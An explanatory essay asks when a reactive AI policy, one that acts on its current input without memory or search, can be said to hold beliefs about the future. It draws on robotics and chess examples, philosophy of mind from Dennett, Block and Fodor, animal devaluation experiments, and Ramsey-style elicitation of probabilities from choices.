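# When a reactive AI policy can be said to hold beliefs about the future

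## What is a reactive policy, and what could count as its belief about the future?

In artificial intelligence, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every input a system can receive. A *reactive policy* depends only on the current input. The system keeps no memory of earlier inputs and does not search through possible outcomes before it acts. A simple thermostat has a reactive policy, and so does a neural network that takes in a chess position and returns a move in one pass. In *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017) used records of successful solutions to train networks that map a planning problem and its current state directly to an action.

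People readily describe reactive policies in terms of belief. Someone who sees a warehouse robot turn away from a corridor may say that it expects the corridor to be blocked, even though the robot may contain no forecast and may have compared no outcomes. The description could still be true in some sense if training left information about blocked corridors in the rule the robot follows. It could also be just a convenient way of speaking, and a quite different description might work equally well.

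### States, actions and values

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork in a corridor. Each branch ends at a door with a parcel behind it, and the robot gets the parcel only if the door opens. The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, such as "robot at the fork" or "robot at the left door, door open". An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as going left or right at the fork. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) writes them as P_ss′(a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. In this example, going left leads to an open door with probability 0.8 and a shut one with probability 0.2, and going right leads to either with probability 0.5.

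*Reward* is a number that scores what happens. Let the left parcel be worth 5, the right parcel 6, and a shut door nothing. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward expected after taking that action, with later rewards discounted. If the robot collects its parcel one step after leaving the fork, and a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its worth, then:

Q(fork, left) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6

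Q(fork, right) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7

The policy with the highest expected reward always goes left, although the better parcel is on the right. Once training or an engineer has found this policy, the robot doesn't need the numbers. It does as well by following the instruction "at the fork, go left" as by doing the whole calculation, and that instruction is a reactive policy.

Real robots rarely receive the full state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the state from the *observation*, which is whatever the sensors deliver, and defines a policy as a map from the whole history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. In a known environment with a fully observed state, a policy can ignore the history without performing worse, because the current state already contains everything from the past that affects the next state. When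 the sensors miss part of the state, a reactive policy can perform worse than one that uses the history.

### Memory, models and search

Writers often conflate three distinctions: whether a policy has memory, whether its training involved learning a model of the environment, and whether the system searches when it acts. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), for instance, describes model-based learning as using a model to simulate the consequences of actions at decision time, which links how a system is trained to how it acts. Chess programs show why it is useful to keep the three distinctions separate.

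Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through lines of play, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a network to reproduce the estimates. In play, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score, without searching. The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. Because the network's input is the current position with almost no history, it cannot detect an approaching draw by repetition, which happens when the same position occurs three times. It can also switch back and forth between two winning plans, since it has no record of which one it began. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports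 that a newer chess system, SOLIS, also fails to detect repetition, and that an opponent can exploit this to escape from a lost position.

A policy that does not search can still use history. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that was trained on the output of a tree search and picks each move from a single evaluation. The network was rated 2374 on a scale that put the best network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. By default, its input includes the seven previous positions as well as the current one. The network keeps no internal state between moves, but its action still depends on the past, so it is not strictly reactive.

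Whether a system searches depends partly on how someone runs it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates the same trained network at 1,658 when it plays directly from its policy and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

How a system is trained is a separate question from how it makes decisions. *Model-free* training works directly from experience, without learning an explicit model of how the environment changes. *Model-based* training learns such a model or uses a ready-made one, but the finished system may not use the model to make decisions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls using a model while acting *decision-time planning*, and using it to improve the agent between encounters with the real environment *background planning*. As Zhu describes, a policy can train on simulated experience generated by a learned model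 and then select actions directly. Model-based training can therefore produce a reactive policy.

A shelf-packing robot illustrates all three distinctions. Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, trained it with DISCO. During training, a tree search tries out sequences of grasps and placements in a physics simulator. For each placement, DISCO calculates the fraction of explored branches beyond it that ended in success, and a value network learns to predict that fraction from the camera data and the proposed placement. A second network learns to propose placements. After training, the robot no longer uses the search or the simulator. It takes in the current scene, generates some candidate placements and carries out the one with the highest predicted chance of success. In simulation, it packed 80% of shelves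 with unfamiliar object layouts, compared with 20% for a reinforcement-learning baseline. When the robot loads a tray with dishes, its value network gives high scores to cup positions near the edge, which leave room for later plates.

This policy has no memory and does no search when it acts, yet it takes into account objects it has not yet picked up. Saha and colleagues trained it with a tree search that used the simulator as its model of the dynamics throughout, so the training was model-based even though the system did not learn a dynamics model.

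A network trained to imitate a planner does not necessarily acquire the planner's foresight. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two mismatches in chess. The moves a search examines most are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that will not search, and games played with search pass through different positions from those the weaker, searchless player reaches by itself. Experiments are needed to determine how much lookahead such a network retains, and some have found traces of it.

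### Brooks's challenge

The argument for doing without internal models predates these systems. In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues summarize his view as saying that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without needing to learn explicit representations of the world. For example, a robot doesn't need to store a description of a corridor if it can look at the corridor again.

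A comment under the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes an agent that solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. The rule works in a maze whose walls all connect. The agent seems to be seeking the exit, but the commenter found it hard to see a model in it. The geometry of the maze makes the rule reliable, and a person who says the agent expects the exit to lie further along the wall is describing that geometry from outside the agent.

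Brooks drew the same conclusion about robots. The University at Buffalo's *Brooks*, a set of notes on the essay, quotes the claim that representations "appear only in the eye or mind of the observer". The notes equate this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They also allow that language, reasoning and problem solving may need representations. David Kirsh raised the question of how far the approach could go in the title of his paper in the same volume, "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?"

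Brooks makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that designers need not build an explicit model into a robot or train it to learn one. Richens and colleagues think the success of model-free agents has largely confirmed this. The second is that the finished robot contains no model, and here they cite growing evidence that model-free agents learn implicit models anyway. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy good at reaching many different goals must encode a model of its environment.

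### Three things "belief" might mean

In the fork example, an observer might know only that the robot goes left every day. What that observer can conclude about the doors depends on which of three things we mean by "belief".

A *recoverable prediction* is a prediction that an outsider can compute from the policy, whether or not the policy uses it. Suppose an observer sees the robot go left, knows that the left and right parcels are worth 5 and 6, and has good reason to think that training found the better action. Write p_L and p_R for the chances that the left and right doors open. Then 5 × p_L must be at least 6 × p_R, so the left door is at least 1.2 times as likely to open as the right one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the right door opens at most five times in six. The observer can't infer these predictions from the robot's behaviour without the parcel values and the assumption about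 training. If that assumption is dropped, the robot might be going left for another reason, such as the installer having set it to do so because painters were at work on the right.

An *as-if belief* is a probability assignment under which the policy's choices would be rational. The probabilities need not match the doors' actual chances of opening. Going left is rational if the left door has a 0.8 chance of opening and the right door 0.5, but also if the chances are 0.3 and 0.1. In the second case, the robot goes left while "believing" that the left door will probably stay shut. So even if we know what the parcels are worth, we can't conclude from the robot going left that it believes the left door will open. A badly trained robot has as-if beliefs too. If the true chances were 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, always going left would be a poor policy, but it would be rational for a robot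 that had the two figures reversed.

An *internal forecast* is a state inside the system that carries information about a future event and causally shapes the system's actions. To find one, an observer has to look inside the system. Suppose one robot holds only the instruction to go left, while another stores 3.6 for left and 2.7 for right and takes the branch with the larger number. Both go left, so they look the same from outside. If 3.6 is changed to 2.0, the second robot turns right, but the first has no such number to change. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a similar example of two noughts-and-crosses players that play exactly the same game, although one works out its moves from the rules and the other reads them from a giant table.

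Even the stored 3.6 is a forecast of reward, and it isn't obviously a forecast about the door. It is the probability that the door opens multiplied by the value of the parcel, so a door half as likely to open and a parcel worth twice as much would give the same number. A clearer example would be a robot with a camera and an internal signal that rises when light shows under the left door, where light usually means that someone is in and will open it. If that signal influences where the robot goes, it is an internal forecast that the door will open. If the robot would go left regardless of the signal, the signal still carries the information but doesn't meet the definition.

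### Now and next

In the example of the light under the door, the belief that someone is in the room is about the current state, while the belief that the door will open is a prediction. Transition probabilities connect the two. If the chance that someone is in the room is 0.9, and the door opens with probability 0.85 when someone is in and 0.35 otherwise, then the chance that it opens is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8.

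The term *belief state* can be confusing here because it is the standard term for a belief about the present. Zhu defines it as the probability distribution over the current state, given the history of observations and actions. A system can update this distribution by projecting it forward through the transition probabilities and then correcting the result with the new observation. That takes memory, which a reactive policy lacks, though a single observation may still carry a good deal of information about what the sensors do not show directly. Richens and colleagues use *world model* only for an approximation to the transition probabilities, which excludes representations of the present state alone. On that usage, showing that a network encodes where every chess piece stands does not show that it encodes anything about the next move.

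### When an attribution is well defined

An attribution of belief is well defined, or *identified*, when the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer. With the same data, a coarse claim can be well defined when a more precise one is not. For the robot at the fork, with known parcels and successful training, "the left door is at least 1.2 times as likely to open as the right" is well defined, but "the left door opens with probability 0.8" is not.

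More varied behaviour narrows the range of beliefs that a policy's behaviour is consistent with. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the robot is competent, its choice is evidence of which course is more likely to succeed. A policy that accepts many goals of this kind provides evidence about many such comparisons, rather than just one, as with the robot at the fork. Their claim that the world model is identifiable therefore depends on their assumptions as well as on the policy. One of these assumptions is that the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would, or at least at some guaranteed fraction of that rate.

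A unique answer may still be false if the observer at the fork wrongly assumes that training succeeded, because the calculation will still give a definite bound for the right door. Uniqueness also doesn't show that the robot uses that bound. Without the assumptions, the observer can't even choose between "it believes the left door is more likely to open" and "it believes the doors are equally likely to open, and the left parcel is worth more".

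## Do theories of belief allow a system that only reacts to believe anything?

Whether the robot at the fork believes anything about the doors depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes two opposing views. On the first, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether they have a particular virus. There is a fact inside the person, and observers can only make good guesses about it. On the second, it is like asking whether someone has style or talent, and the answer depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Dennett doubted that any serious theorist held either view in such a simple form. Theories that attribute belief based on a system's behaviour tend to count reactive policies as having beliefs, while theories that attribute it based on what is inside the system are harder for those policies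 to satisfy.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's own theory starts from how we predict behaviour. We could predict when an alarm clock will ring by studying its physics, but it is much easier to assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do. With a person, an animal or a complicated machine, we can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The main rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

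Dennett's account does not rule out beliefs in a reactive policy. His examples range from people to clams and thermostats. The searchless chess networks are much better candidates than a thermostat, because someone who knows chess but nothing about neural networks can predict much of what they do. Dennett noted in *Real Patterns* (1991) that someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves in a chess position. The stance should work about as well on a strong player that does not search.

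The case of the robot with only the instruction to go left is more doubtful. Dennett considers the lectern in a lecture hall. Someone could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett rejects this because the speaker already knew that the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. Anyone who has watched the robot go left every day is in the same position. But a newcomer who knows about the parcels and the doors, and has never seen the robot move, could use the intentional stance to make a real prediction. It would be odd if whether the robot has beliefs depended on what the observer already knew.

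According to *Real Patterns*, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the blocks and listing the changed dots takes fewer if only a few dots were changed, but with enough changes that list becomes so long that the description saves nothing.

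The robot's record is "left, left, left", and "always left" compresses it completely. Adding that the robot thinks the left door is more likely to open makes the description longer without making it more accurate. A list of a chess network's moves in millions of positions would be enormous, and "it wants to win and can see which pieces are under attack" shortens it a good deal. However, several patterns can be real in the same data, so this criterion does not make the belief description the only correct one. Dennett accepted that two sets of beliefs might predict a system about equally well, with no further fact about which set it holds. He thought this hardly ever happens with people, because their connections to the world are many and varied, but it happens easily with thermostats. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is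 about temperature only because of what somebody has wired it to.

Some philosophers want a stricter test. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett allows us to attribute beliefs to a system only if no single mechanistic rule explains the same behaviour. The thermostat fails this test, and so does the robot at the fork. Millhouse (2021) proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as containing a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be enough to interpret the system that way. An observer who needs a long, contrived translation scheme to find beliefs in a robot has probably read them into it. Researchers have also expressed the intentional stance mathematically and compared numerically how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by describing it as an agent or as a device.

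### Dispositions and charity

Another family of theories identifies belief with *dispositions*, which are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Gilbert Ryle compared mental states to brittleness, which he took to be just the fact that a thing breaks easily, not a hidden cause of its breaking. As a first approximation, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a disposition as a set of conditionals of the form "if this input occurs, the system produces that output." A reactive policy is such a set. If beliefs were nothing more than this, the fact that a system only reacts would be no reason to deny that it has them.

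Most dispositional theories require more. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey tied the strength of a belief to how far a person would be prepared to act on it, including in choices the person never faces. Eric Schwitzgebel's more recent theory treats believing something as fitting a broad profile of dispositions, including what one would say, infer and feel. It also allows for cases in between believing and not believing. A person who believes that the left door will open would be surprised to find it shut and would recommend it to a colleague. The robot only goes left, so it fits the profile very badly. A chess network fits the profile for "my knight is in danger" somewhat better, since it may move the knight, defend it or counterattack, depending on the rest of the position, but it still won't be surprised to lose the knight.

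Block also recounts a standard objection to defining beliefs by behaviour, due to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone on offer only if they believe it is an ice cream and not, say, a tube of axle grease. How a desire affects behaviour depends on the person's beliefs, and vice versa, so no belief has a characteristic behaviour of its own. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the same point about animals. The robot at the fork presents the same difficulty, since it might go left because of the doors or because of the parcels. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett concludes that observers cannot interpret a single episode and need to study how an animal responds to whole classes of input.

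Donald Davidson and David Lewis tried to reduce this freedom with a principle of *charity*. On their approach, *interpretivism*, a person believes what an ideal interpreter would conclude they believe, and the interpreter must treat the person as being as reasonable as the evidence allows. Davidson took this to mean attributing mostly true and consistent beliefs, while Lewis took it to mean attributing the beliefs and desires that someone with that history ought to have.

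At the fork, a charitable interpreter takes the robot's probabilities for the two doors to be 0.8 and 0.5 rather than 0.3 and 0.1, because the first pair matches the true chances and the robot's training supplied evidence of them. The badly trained robot is harder to interpret. It goes left although the true chances are 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. An interpreter can attribute false beliefs about the doors to it, or attribute true beliefs and suppose that it values the left parcel at least nine times as much as the right one, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The principle of charity does not determine whether attributing such strange beliefs is worse than attributing such strange desires.

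Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. On that view, the robot, the chess network and every non-human animal lack beliefs, even if attributing beliefs to them predicts their behavior well.

### Inner representations

Jerry Fodor's theory is the best-known version of the view that beliefs are things inside the believer. Dennett summarizes it as the claim that when we attribute beliefs, we are tracking structures in the brain written in a "language of thought". On this theory, each belief has an internal state whose parts correspond roughly to the words in a sentence expressing it. When a person reasons from one belief to another, physical processes in the brain follow the same steps. A belief that the left door will open would therefore share a part with the belief that the left door is green, and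 would combine with a desire for the parcel to cause a turn to the left.

The robot that holds only an instruction has no such states. The robot that stores 3.6 for left and 2.7 for right has internal states that cause its actions, but Fodor's theory requires separate states for the probability and the parcel's value, so that the same belief can combine with a different desire. The robot with a signal that rises when light shows under the door comes closer. A reactive policy could in principle satisfy even Fodor's theory, because it can have structured internal states without memory or search, as long as they form and affect its action within a single pass through a network. Experiments are needed to find out whether any trained network has such states.

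Dennett thought some version of the language of thought would probably turn out to be true of people, but he objected to treating it as obvious. He considered it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern which the intentional stance picks out. Whether a matching pattern in the brain produces it is a separate empirical question. Someone could accept that a chess network's behaviour has such a pattern and still deny that a matching pattern inside the network produces it.

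### The lookup table

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes two noughts-and-crosses players that show how these theories differ. One uses *minimax*, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move on the assumption that the opponent will also play well. The other finds the current position in a table and plays the move listed there. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so the table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 rows, which is few enough to build in practice. The two players make the same moves. If belief depends only on how a system behaves in the game, then either both players have beliefs about how the game will go or neither does. On Fodor's view, one can have such beliefs while the other lacks them, because only the minimax player goes through anything like reasoning.

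Block applied the same idea to conversation. In his thought experiment, programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour in which at least one of them talks sensibly throughout. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. If each new input included the transcript so far, this would be a reactive policy. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

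Block concludes that two systems could have exactly the same actual and potential behaviour even though only one has a mind. His argument is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, rather than belief, because he thought older objections had already refuted behaviourist accounts of belief. But a system without thoughts presumably has no beliefs either.

A behaviourist can reply that we ordinarily judge intelligence by what a thing can do, and that Block has given the word a new meaning. Block answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His play looks brilliant, but people stop giving him credit for it once they learn how he does it. This suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence already depends on how behaviour is produced.

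The chess example is persuasive about machines that only repeat choices someone else made, but a trained policy isn't obviously one of them. The searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from an engine's evaluations, but in a new game it soon reaches positions that the engine never evaluated for it, where no programmer or engine had already chosen its move. Block similarly says that if a machine works by general methods of learning and problem solving, the intelligence it shows is its own, even though people built it.

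Others object that nobody could build the conversation machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with about 100 in an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this does not matter, because the behaviourist is defining intelligence and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If the behaviourist amends the definition to require sensible responses without an explosion in the resources needed, it then includes a condition on what happens inside the machine, and the behaviourist has conceded Block's point.

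Block's reply seems right as an argument about definitions, but the size objection matters more for systems that people build. The same combinatorial explosion is Dennett's main reason for expecting a language of thought in people. He argues that a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, so it must represent them in a compact and extendable way, and language is the only model we have of how to do that. A chess network is also far too small to be a table of every position, so it has to exploit regularities in the game. Those regularities might include what is likely to happen next, but they might also be rules of thumb that involve no forecast, such as which squares are good for a knight.

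In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy held that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. He thought philosophers were wrong to demand that these concepts apply in every conceivable case and to discard them when they do not. On that view, our confusion about a table larger than the universe is little help in deciding whether to attribute beliefs to a chess program.

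### Rats and unwanted food

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for belief and desire that psychologists could run on animals. Under this test, an action should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from a rational combination of the two. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates and defends the proposal. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarizes the requirements as a *belief criterion*, evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and a *desire criterion*, evidence that it wants that outcome.

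The main experimental method is *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then conditioned the experimental group to dislike the food that the lever had produced, and the control group to dislike the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the lever had produced sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived.

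In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. The rats received no food during the test, so they could not have learned during it that pressing now produced something nasty. They must have used what they already knew about which food the lever produced, together with their new dislike of it. Later tests found that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite after illness does not explain the difference.

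Rats do not always pass the devaluation test. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe how animals keep working for an outcome they no longer want after extended training. Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit*. Tricomi and colleagues found the same change in people, with devaluation affecting the responses of a group with little training but not those of a group with a lot. So the test classifies particular actions at particular stages of learning, and a rat that presses a lever out of habit may still do other things because it wants the results. Another test addresses the belief criterion more directly. The experimenter makes the food equally available whether or not the rat presses, and the pressing declines if it is goal-directed.

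Heyes and Dickinson give an example of behaviour that fails their test for belief. A pigeon had learned that a small visual signal preceded food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then made each peck cancel the food. The pecking gradually died out, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. One bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in this situation might reasonably go on believing that approach works, since it still gets food some of the time, about 30% in one experiment with chicks. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the bird resumed pecking because of food it had received by not pecking, which makes no sense if a belief that pecking brings food is guiding it.

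They add that well-adapted behaviour is poor evidence of belief. Evolution makes automatic responses look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, so researchers have to test the animal where the usual connections between actions and outcomes no longer hold. The same applies to a policy in the environment where it was trained.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because the experimenter may not have changed the desire. In several studies that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that had been made ill pressed the lever less only if they had since tasted the sucrose again, though Robert Rescorla found an effect without a second tasting. In Balleine and colleagues' own experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Making the rats ill reduced the second action straight away, but it reduced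 the first only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again.

### Goals as inputs

A fixed reactive policy with no goal among its inputs cannot pass a devaluation test. If the company no longer wants the left parcel, the parcel's value drops from 5 to 0, but the fork looks the same, so the policy still outputs "go left". The robot that stores 3.6 and 2.7 also fails, because 3.6 was calculated from the old value and won't change until somebody retrains the robot. Dolan and Dayan connect habits with model-free learning for much the same reason. The exception is a policy whose input already reflects the change, such as one that receives a hunger signal.

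A policy that fails the devaluation test may still contain predictions. The robot with the light signal may have an internal forecast that the left door will open, but it will still go left for a worthless parcel because a change in the outcome's value cannot alter how it uses the forecast. The devaluation test therefore requires more than the definition of an internal forecast does.

A *goal-conditioned* policy takes a goal as part of its input, so its action is π(s, g) and can change when g changes. Suppose the robot stores the chances 0.8 and 0.5 and receives the current values of the parcels each time it reaches the fork. If the left parcel is worth 0, left scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 and right still scores 2.7, so the robot goes right. It needs no memory of past inputs, no retraining and no search through sequences of actions. The belief criterion is harder for the robot to meet. If somebody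 swapped the parcels behind the closed doors, a rat could learn this from a few trials, but a reactive policy that is no longer training could adjust only if the swap were visible from the fork.

A test of this kind also separates the two noughts-and-crosses players. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player, given the new rules, works out new moves, while the table keeps completing rows. So the players are alike only in the ordinary game, not in all their potential behaviour. A commenter on the forum post made a related point about how much depends on the range of situations, saying that strong model-free systems often seem goal-directed too, and that the difference between habit and goal-direction is probably one of degree.

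A bigger table, with one set of entries for each version of the rules, would restore the match and pass the devaluation test. It would need at most 39,366 rows. Block's argument therefore applies to the devaluation test as well, because it is still a test of behaviour. But adding goals makes a table grow very quickly. If there are 50 possible outcomes and a goal can include or leave out each of them, there are 2⁵⁰ goals, or about 10¹⁵, for every state. A policy of practical size that did well on most of them would have to reuse something across goals. It could reuse knowledge of what each action leads to or, in some environments, a rule of thumb such as keeping one hand on the wall of a maze.

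## How are probabilities derived from choices?

If a goal-conditioned robot changes direction when the parcels' values change, an observer can use the point at which it switches to compare the chances it gives each door of opening. The robot that stores a chance of 0.8 for the left door and 0.5 for the right also receives the current value of each parcel. When the left parcel is worth 5, the robot goes left if the right parcel is worth less than 8 and right if it is worth more, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.5 × 8. An observer who knows only this switching point, and assumes that the robot maximises expected value, can work out that it treats the left door as 1.6 times as likely to open as the right one. The observer can't work out the two chances themselves, since 0.4 and 0.25 would give the same switching point.

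*Elicitation* means inferring a probability from an agent's choices under designed stakes. With suitable stakes, it can recover the probability as a single number. A *representation theorem* shows that an agent whose choices as a whole obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected *utility* under some probabilities. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

### Matching a known chance

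One way to measure an agent's probability for an event E doesn't require knowing how much the agent values anything. The agent chooses between winning a prize if E occurs and winning the same prize with a known chance r, for example by drawing a winning ball from an urn in which r × 100 of the 100 balls win. The experimenter varies r. If the agent bets on E when r is below 0.62 and on the urn when r is above 0.62, its probability for E is 0.62.

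To see why, let p be the agent's probability for E, and let U and N be its utilities for the prize and for nothing. At the switching point, the two options are equally good:

pU + (1 − p)N = rU + (1 − r)N

This simplifies to (p − r)(U − N) = 0, so p = r unless the agent values the prize and getting nothing equally. At the fork, an engineer could put identical parcels behind both doors, fit the right-hand door with a lock that opens with probability r, and show r on a sign. If the robot with the stored chances could read the sign, it would switch doors at r = 0.8.

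The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent however the agent wins it. Suppose the event is rain and the prize is an umbrella, which the agent values at 10 in rain and 2 in dry weather. If the agent's probability for rain is 0.5, a bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. A ticket that wins with chance r regardless of the weather is worth r × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 6r. The agent switches between the bet and the ticket at r = 5/6, so the experimenter records a probability of about 0.83 for rain instead of 0.5.

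The agent must also treat known and unknown chances alike, and people often don't. *On rereading Savage* (2021) discusses Ellsberg's paradox, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds. Given an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, someone who avoids such bets might switch at 0.45 whether betting on red or on black. The two numbers add up to 0.9, but the ball must be red or black, so they cannot both be probabilities.

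Older definitions of subjective probability used betting prices. Under these definitions, an agent has a probability of 0.62 for E if it considers a ticket that pays 100 when E occurs to be worth exactly 62. *On rereading Savage* points out that this in effect measures utility in money. Suppose an agent's probability for E is 0.62, but its utility is the square root of the money it receives. The ticket then has an expected utility of 0.62 × √100 = 6.2, the same as a certain payment of 38.44. An experimenter who reads that price as a probability would report 0.38 instead of 0.62.

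### Scoring a stated probability

A *proper scoring rule* applies to an agent that can state a probability. It pays the agent according to its statement and what then happens, and the agent expects the best score by stating the probability it actually holds. With the quadratic rule, an agent that states q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if E occurs and q² if it does not. If its real probability is p, the penalty it expects is

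p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest at q = p. An agent with a probability of 0.62 expects a penalty of about 0.24 if it says so, and 0.31 if it says 0.9.

This works only if the agent's utility rises in proportion to its score and it has no other stake in E. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the penalty, and the agent's utility is again the square root of the payment. The agent then does best by stating about 0.59, because a less extreme answer makes its payment less variable. Experimenters can avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, because expected utility rises in proportion to those chances. A policy that can only output "left" or "right" cannot state a probability, but researchers can try scoring rules and bets on language models.

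### Ramsey's construction

All these methods assume either a known chance or something about the agent's values. Frank Ramsey sketched a way to derive both utilities and probabilities from preferences alone in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs the method in four steps. The method uses prospects of the form "X if P, and Y if not". Ramsey assumed that the value of such a prospect is the average of the values of X and Y, weighted by the agent's degrees of belief in P and not-P.

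Suppose a human courier at the fork can compare any two prospects. Ramsey first needs a proposition that the courier considers exactly as likely as not. It must also be *ethically neutral*, meaning that its truth makes no difference to how much the courier wants anything else. One example is that a coin will land heads. The courier would rather have a camera than nothing, but is indifferent between "a camera if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, a camera if tails". If either side seemed more likely, the courier would prefer the prospect that gives the camera on that side. So the courier's degree of belief in heads is 0.5.

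We can then use the coin to compare differences in value. Suppose the courier prefers "a camera if heads, a pen if tails" to "a book if heads, a lamp if tails". Since both sides of the coin have the same weight, the camera and the pen are together worth more to the courier than the book and the lamp. The camera's value therefore exceeds the book's by more than the lamp's exceeds the pen's.

Ramsey's method next sets up a scale of value, on which the camera is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If the courier is indifferent between a lamp and a coin toss for the camera, the lamp gets 0.5. Anything the courier considers as good as a coin toss between the lamp and the camera gets 0.75. Repeating this step makes the scale as fine as necessary.

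Finally, the scale measures belief in any other proposition. The courier considers the prospect "a camera if the left door opens, nothing if not", and looks for an outcome Z that is exactly as good. Writing V for value, the general formula for a prospect "X if P, Y if not" is

degree of belief in P = (V(Z) − V(Y)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

If Z has the value 0.8, the courier's degree of belief that the left door will open is (0.8 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.8. Using only the first five midpoints, the observer could conclude that this value lies between 0.78 and 0.81.

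The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. Someone else could use 32 and 212, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers to the same temperatures. The degree of belief would stay the same, because the formula divides one difference in value by another, which cancels out the change of scale.

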